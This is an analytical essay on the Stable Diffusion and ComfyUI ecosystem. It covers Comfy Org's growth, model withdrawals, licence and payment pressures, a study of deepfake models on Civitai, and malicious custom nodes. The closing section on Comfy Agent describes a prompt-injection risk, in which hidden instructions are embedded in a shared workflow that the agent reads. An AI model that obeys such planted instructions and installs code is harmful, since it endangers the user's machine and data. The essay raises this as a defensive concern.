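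In the same session, Mostaque promised grants and competitions to reward people who did "great things for the community". He also said that without its researchers Stability AI would be a "nice front end company that does a bit of model deployment". He evidently regarded the models as the company's real work and interfaces as something others could supply. Outside developers did supply the interfaces for people who ran the models at home, so Stability AI had no control over the software its most committed users saw every day.

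### Comfy Org

By 2024 the company was losing the people who had made its models. In March, Fortune (2024) reported that Mostaque had resigned as chief executive after quarrels with investors and "waves of senior staff departures". Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Patrick Esser, three of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion, founded Black Forest Labs, which released a competing model family, Flux, that August.

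Comfyanonymous also left Stability AI. In June 2024, a post on ComfyUI's blog announced the resignation and the founding of Comfy Org with five partners. One was mcmonkey4eva, so Stability AI lost the developers of both its own interface and ComfyUI, the engine underneath it. Another was Dr.Lt.Data, who maintained the most widely used tool for installing custom nodes. Comfyanonymous admitted to being "a bit overwhelmed" and said that the new team would work through ComfyUI's many problems. The team planned to focus on models for images, video and audio, in that order, make the program more comfortable to use, and set basic standards to make custom nodes safer to install.

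The only reason the post gives for the resignation is a belief that "true open source" is the best way forward. It calls closed-source AI "a dead end and a waste of time". Comfy Org soon became more flexible. Later that year, comfyanonymous told Latent Space that ComfyUI had official custom nodes for some closed models, which run on the model owners' computers, but that somebody else handled those nodes. The plan was to make money by charging for running workflows in the cloud and selling some services to large companies, while keeping the program itself free.

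In April 2026, Comfy Org's *ComfyUI raises $30M to scale open-source AI for creative production* announced a funding round led by the investment firm Craft. The round valued the company at $500 million and brought its total funding to $47 million. The post also gives the public name of ComfyUI's creator, Yannik Marek. Part of the money is for Comfy Cloud, a paid service for people without a powerful graphics card and for studios with strict security requirements. The customers the company showcases are professionals, such as Silverside AI, an advertising studio that used ComfyUI for a Super Bowl commercial for the vodka brand Svedka.

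In a funding announcement, Comfy Org reports 4 million users, more than 60,000 nodes built by contributors, and more than 150,000 downloads a day. It doesn't say how it counts a user. At 150,000 a day, downloads would reach 4.5 million in a month, more than the total number of users, so most must be updates, repeat installations or automated copies on servers. The figures leave little doubt that ComfyUI is widely used, but they are a poor guide to how many people open it in a given week.

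Comfy Org's relationship with model makers is very different from the one comfyanonymous had at Stability AI. The company wants every major model to work in ComfyUI on its release day, and is forming partnerships to guarantee this. Black Forest Labs had already worked with it this way in 2024 on Flux Tools, a set of editing models. ComfyUI no longer needs Stability AI, whose latest version of Stable Diffusion is still 3.5, from October 2024. Companies that release open image models now have a strong reason to make sure they run in ComfyUI.

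Control of ComfyUI has moved from a person to a company. For most of the project's history, comfyanonymous alone reviewed code changes and kept the repository in a personal GitHub account. Comfy Org announced that it would take over the repository by 6 January 2026, so that more people could review contributions and the project could use better security tools. It also promised to set up "open governance" for the project's ownership eventually, but gave no date or details. In its funding announcement, Comfy Org promises that ComfyUI will always stay open and that people will always be able to run it on their own machines. Users have some protection if it breaks this promise, because ComfyUI's open-source licence, the GPL, lets anyone continue developing the versions already published.

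### The web UI's stars

AUTOMATIC1111's web UI has no company behind it, and its development has largely stalled, but it still has more GitHub stars than ComfyUI. Stars are bookmarks that people often cite as a measure of a project's popularity. AUTOMATIC1111's GitHub profile showed 162,000 stars for the web UI in April 2026, while ComfyUI had 122,000 in July 2026. The profile also showed 30,300 forks of the web UI, most of which are probably copies that nobody develops.

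Few people take a star back, so the total reflects the attention a project has attracted over its lifetime, and the growth rate is a better guide to recent interest. The web UI had 136,000 stars in July 2024 and gained 26,000 over the next 21 months. ComfyUI had just over 60,000 around the end of 2024 and doubled that in about a year and a half. The web UI was still attracting newcomers, perhaps because so many tutorials recommend it, but ComfyUI was attracting them more than twice as fast.

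ComfyUI's developers released version 0.46.0 on 18 November 2026. SemanticDiff's *AUTOMATIC1111/stable-diffusion-webui*, a page that tracks proposed changes to the web UI's code, lists seven that outsiders submitted between 4 August and 6 September 2026. One repairs the labels on X/Y/Z plots, which newer versions of an image library had broken, and another speeds up Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Apple computers. All seven appear as open, meaning that nobody with control of the repository had yet accepted or rejected them.

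## How models and add-ons spread, and who can stop them

Stability AI lost sole control of Stable Diffusion before the public release, when the weights it had shared with academics leaked. NovelAI's models and SDXL 0.9 leaked later. A leaked checkpoint works as well as an official one, and nobody can recall the copies. Anyone who wants to limit what people do with open models therefore has to target future versions or the websites where people get their files.

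### Training data and default filters

Stability AI published Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, three months after the first release. In *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, Meyer (2022) wrote that its pictures were noticeably better but the company's choices were proving controversial.

Stability AI had removed nude and sexual pictures from the training data. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Mostaque said this was to protect against child abuse. A model that can draw both children and sexual scenes can combine them, so he told users that an open model had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW" (sexual content).

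Developers can't sort millions of pictures by hand, so they use a classifier that estimates the probability that each one is unsafe, and drop those above a threshold. To make the next version, 2.1, Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2 for another 55,000 steps with the threshold at 0.1, then for 155,000 steps with it at 0.98, according to the model card in Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*. The lower threshold would exclude a beach photograph that scored 0.3, and the higher one would keep it. A strict filter therefore removes many harmless pictures of people from the training data, and Stability AI seems to have decided that its first one was too strict.

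Users accused Stability AI of censorship. Unstable Diffusion, a community group that made sexual image models, planned a Kickstarter campaign to pay for unrestricted models. Other users found that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to a prompt no longer worked, and suspected the company of removing the work of Rutkowski, a game artist who had objected to such imitations. Mostaque denied this and said the cause was the new text encoder, which came from LAION, a group that publishes training data. OpenAI's CLIP had learned the names of many artists and celebrities that LAION's encoder had not. If the encoder hasn't learned an artist's name, it gives the U-Net no useful information about that name, even if the U-Net was trained on the artist's pictures.

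Mostaque answered both complaints by saying that users could train the missing content back in. He compared the model to a pizza base that people could top as they liked, and said it was much easier to add content to a model than to remove it. This was a fair reply to the artists, but it weakened the safety argument, because people who want abusive images can retrain the model too. With LoRA files, only one person has to do the training and everybody else can download the result. Filtering the data mainly stops people who wouldn't put any effort into misusing a model.

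Many users stayed with version 1.5. More than two years later, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) reported in *Deepfakes on Demand* that people were still downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. It and SDXL were the most popular versions of Stable Diffusion there, though, as with ComfyUI's figures, downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model. The missing nudity was probably only part of the reason users stayed with 1.5. They had already collected add-ons for it, and these didn't work with a model that had a different text encoder.

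The reference code for the first version also had a safety filter, but it bound only the people who kept it.

### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 2

In late 2025, the weights of Stable Diffusion 2 disappeared from Stability AI's pages on Hugging Face, and the company's code repository disappeared from GitHub. In *Repository Not Found for url*, a thread on an online course provider's forum, a student reports that an optional image-generation exercise failed because the program could no longer download the model.

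The missing code also broke new installations of AUTOMATIC1111's web UI, because the installer copies Stability AI's repository from GitHub. *Issue installing Stable Diffusion*, a thread on a Linux forum, includes a log of the installer trying the old address, getting an error and stopping. The web UI still needed a folder of Stability AI's code three years after the company had said it couldn't support the program. Existing installations had their own copy and kept working.

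Volunteers soon supplied replacements. According to *Stability AI Removed Stable Diffusion Repository*, a web page written by an AI system, the web UI's developers changed the installer to use a copy kept by a volunteer known as w-e-w. In *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user who missed the model's colours and "creative freedom" asked for it back, and another replied with links to copies of the weights.

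It isn't clear why Stability AI withdrew the model. The AI-written page says the company was retiring outdated models and preparing for EU AI Act requirements due in 2026. This is plausible but unconfirmed, and language models can invent plausible motives.

Whatever the reason, the withdrawal inconvenienced students and newcomers more than it stopped misuse. It also removed the official copies of a version trained on filtered data, while version 1.5, which the company had filtered less, remained easy to get.

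### Licences, websites and payment companies

A licence has more effect on a website than on a person at home, because Stability AI can easily see what a large public website offers but has no way to see what somebody makes at home. The new version of Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which took effect on 31 July 2025, prohibits sexually explicit content and covers everyone who uses the company's technology, including people who run the weights on their own computers.

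Civitai, which also runs an image generator on its own computers, was the website most affected. Its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that from 30 July the generator would no longer offer the models covered by the policy, including Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5. Civitai also barred 563 LoRAs, merged models and other derivatives from the generator, and said it would remove fewer than 6,000 sexual or other adult images.

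All 563 files stayed available for download, so anyone with a suitable interface could still use them. Civitai said that few people had used them. The changes did not affect Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL, the versions people used most, probably because Stability AI had released them under earlier licences. The original licence is irrevocable and doesn't forbid sexual content in general.

Payment companies had already won a larger concession from Civitai. In May 2025, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images of real people, including innocent ones. Civitai said it had to do this to continue talks with payment companies. It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. This time Civitai removed the model files themselves. The payment companies had power that Stability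 AI lacked, because a website that can't take payments will soon have trouble staying open. But the ban couldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded.

### How many deepfake models people shared

Before the ban, Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute studied Civitai using data up to December 2024. They counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which had been downloaded about 14.9 million times in total. Most were LoRAs, and almost all were meant to produce realistic pictures of a particular person. Some of these people were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

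The researchers then searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, the competing model from Black Forest Labs, and read the names and descriptions of 15,349 of them. They classified about 2,080 as deepfake models, meaning that the uploader intended them to depict an identifiable person. Of these, 96% depicted women. They found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented, and many uploaders hinted at sexual use in their descriptions.

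Hawkins and colleagues counted files and downloads but, for ethical reasons, generated no images. Their figures are a poor basis for estimating the number of victims, because one download can lead to thousands of images or none, and because models shared privately aren't counted. The figures do show that models were shared publicly on a large scale, and that a few people uploaded many of them. Of the 2,804 users who had uploaded a "Celebrity" model, one had uploaded 975. Banning the most active uploaders would therefore have removed a sizeable share of the models, at least until they opened new accounts.

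A website's rules also seem to matter. The researchers found 799 deepfake variants of Stable Diffusion on Civitai but only 11 on Hugging Face, whose rules forbid content that depicts people without their consent. Some of this difference must come from the two sites' users, since Hugging Face is mainly for machine-learning developers. Hugging Face also hosted 186 deepfake variants of Flux despite its rules. Civitai enforced some of its rules well. It prohibited photorealistic models of minors, and the researchers found none there.

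Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out. By December, deepfakes made up 44% of new Flux LoRAs in the researchers' sample from Civitai. In less than five months, people had downloaded deepfake versions of Flux from Civitai about 722,000 times, compared with 759,000 downloads for the Stable Diffusion deepfakes in the sample.

This comparison is rough because the search found only models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names and left out those with few downloads. It found 1,884 deepfake models on Civitai, a small part of the 34,439 with the "Celebrity" tag. Uploaders may also have been more likely to include a model's name in their titles when the model was new.

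Hawkins and colleagues suggest that Flux's transformer design made it cheaper to adapt with LoRA. But volunteers were already training LoRAs for Stable Diffusion's U-Net, which works differently. Flux's better pictures probably explain more of the jump.

The study doesn't measure what the interfaces contributed, although it cites a ComfyUI tutorial on training LoRAs as evidence that training them is easy. A LoRA needs a program to load it, and AUTOMATIC1111's web UI and ComfyUI let people do that without writing code. The interfaces probably increased the number of people who could make deepfakes, but it is hard to say by how much, because the download figures don't record which program people used, and some may have used an online generator.

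Interface makers can do something about misuse. Invoke, which makes an interface for image models, joined a set of child-safety commitments in July 2024, three months after Civitai (Portnoff, 2025, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*). But if AUTOMATIC1111 or comfyanonymous had blocked certain files in their open-source interfaces, somebody could have published a fork without the block. Removing a file from a website at least makes it harder to find.

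### The case for openness

People who favour open models value the same lack of control. The Decoder quotes a moderator of Unstable Diffusion who argued that "an artist's brush is not blocked from drawing anything" and that AI tools shouldn't be either. An artist who runs a model at home can keep prompts and unfinished work private, and doesn't have to worry that a company will change the model halfway through a project. If Stable Diffusion 2 had been available only through Stability AI's website, nobody could have supplied copies after it was withdrawn, and the people who preferred its style would have lost it for good.

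Researchers benefit too, because they can examine the weights, test a model for bias and retrain it with different data without asking the company for permission. The deepfake study itself depended partly on openness, since the models and their download counts were public. Outsiders would find it much harder to count deepfakes made with a closed service, but the company running the service could see the requests and block them. Hawkins and colleagues note that such filters often make these images harder to produce with closed models.

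The comparison with a brush ignores the skill required. People made fake nude pictures with Photoshop long before Stable Diffusion, but a convincing one took time and practice. With a LoRA that someone else has made, a user only has to type a sentence. Open models benefit the artists and researchers who choose to use them, but they also harm the women in these pictures, who had no say.

Companies can't take back the models they have released, but their decisions about the next one still matter. The jump after the release of Flux suggests that older models weren't good enough for everyone who wanted deepfakes. This is evidence against the argument that it is too late to restrict anything because version 1.5 will always be available.

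### Add-ons that attack their users

Openness also puts users at risk, because extensions and custom nodes are code written by strangers. In June 2024, a Reddit user warned that a custom node named ComfyUI_LLMVISION was stealing data. Shortly after installing it, the user had noticed a wave of attempts to log in to personal accounts. vpnMentor's *ComfyUI Users Targeted by Malicious Custom Node* (2024) examined the code and confirmed the warning. The node took browser passwords, card details and browsing history, and sent them to a Discord server. The node's developer had hidden the harmful code in fake versions of software libraries from OpenAI and Anthropic, so someone reading only the node's own code could have missed it.

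SentinelOne's *NullBulge* links the node to a series of attacks on AI tool users by NullBulge, which presented itself as a group of anti-AI activists. In a related case, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in May 2025, in *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee’s Computer*, that a 25-year-old Californian had admitted posting a fake AI art program online. A Disney employee downloaded it on a personal computer, where the hacker found the employee's work login and used it to copy about 1.1 terabytes of data from Disney's internal chat channels. He then threatened the employee while posing as a member of NullBulge, and published the data when he got no reply. At least two other people had installed the program. The prosecutors don't name ComfyUI, but 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty* identifies the program as a ComfyUI extension.

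A custom node can also be dangerous even when its author has done nothing wrong. Comfy Org's *ComfyUI statement on the Ultralytics crypto miner situation* describes how two versions of the Python package ultralytics contained a cryptocurrency miner. ComfyUI itself doesn't need the package, but some very popular custom nodes do. The miner affected only Mac and Linux computers, probably because the attackers wanted to reach servers.

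Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) found more than 1,000 copies of ComfyUI that anyone on the internet could reach without a password. Attackers were searching for them, installing malicious nodes if necessary, and using the machines to mine cryptocurrency and relay internet traffic. Most home users run ComfyUI on a computer that outsiders can't reach, so they don't face this danger.

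### The registry's checks

Comfy Org's main defence is its registry, a public collection of custom nodes that users can install. The company's *ComfyUI 2025 Jan Security Update* (2025) announced limits on several risky practices, including the use of "eval" and "exec", Python functions that run text as code. If a node passes text from a workflow to either function, a malicious workflow can take over the user's computer, even if the node's author meant no harm. The company also planned to stop nodes from installing other packages while running and to block deliberately unreadable code.

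Comfy Org planned to give authors time to adapt by starting with warnings and then, after about three months, blocking all public nodes that used eval or exec. One reader objected that dangerous nodes should be removed immediately, since good developers would quickly fix theirs. An immediate ban would have been safer, but it would have broken many people's workflows. In its *Standards*, Comfy Org now prohibits these practices and promises to work with authors whose nodes still break the rules.

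According to ComfyUI's documentation, the registry will scan every node and mark those that pass. Comfy Org's *Upscaler-4K Malicious Node Pack Post Mortem* reports that a user published two packs containing malware between 17 and 19 October 2025. An automated scanner flagged them on 21 October. Dr.Lt.Data reviewed the code that evening and confirmed the malware, and the company banned the packs the same day.

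The human review was fast, but the scanner's warning came two to four days after the packs appeared, and users had downloaded them 790 times by then. A scan before publication would have protected these users if it had detected the malware. One reader commented that ComfyUI's installation tool still offered the packs after the ban.

Comfy Org had said in January 2025 that it wanted to experiment with a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer, and to add a way to disable malicious nodes remotely. A sandbox would help even when the scanner missed a malicious node. Remote disabling would give Comfy Org a power over people's installations that Stability AI never had over its released weights, although it might not work on nodes that users had installed by hand.

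### Comfy Agent

On 4 December 2026, Comfy Org brought Comfy Agent, an AI assistant, to the desktop version of ComfyUI. A user describes a picture or a task, and the agent builds and runs the workflow. It can also write a new custom node, install it and connect it to the graph, according to *Comfy Agent is now available in Desktop* (Zhang, 2026). The agent can do this only in the local version. Its language model runs online, so users pay for the conversation, though they can run workflows on their own machines for free.

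This could make users safer in one respect, because someone who needs a single function no longer has to install a large pack by a stranger who may want to steal passwords. But users now have to trust code written by a language model, and many can't read it. The registry's scanner is designed for published nodes, so it offers no obvious protection against a faulty node that exists on only one computer. Zhang doesn't mention any other check.

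The agent does have some limits. Comfy Org's documentation, written before the desktop release, describes two settings for running workflows. In "Ask" mode, which Comfy Org's *Comfy Agent* gives as the default, the agent needs approval before each run, and in "Auto" mode it doesn't. The agent can edit a workflow in either mode, but it asks before deleting nodes. These limits may not cover installing new code, which matters because a custom node can run code as soon as ComfyUI loads it.

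If a user gives the agent a shared image with an embedded workflow, the agent also receives the workflow, and a stranger could have hidden instructions in it. Language models sometimes follow instructions they find in what they read. If the agent can write and install programs on the computer, following those instructions could do much more damage than producing a bad picture.
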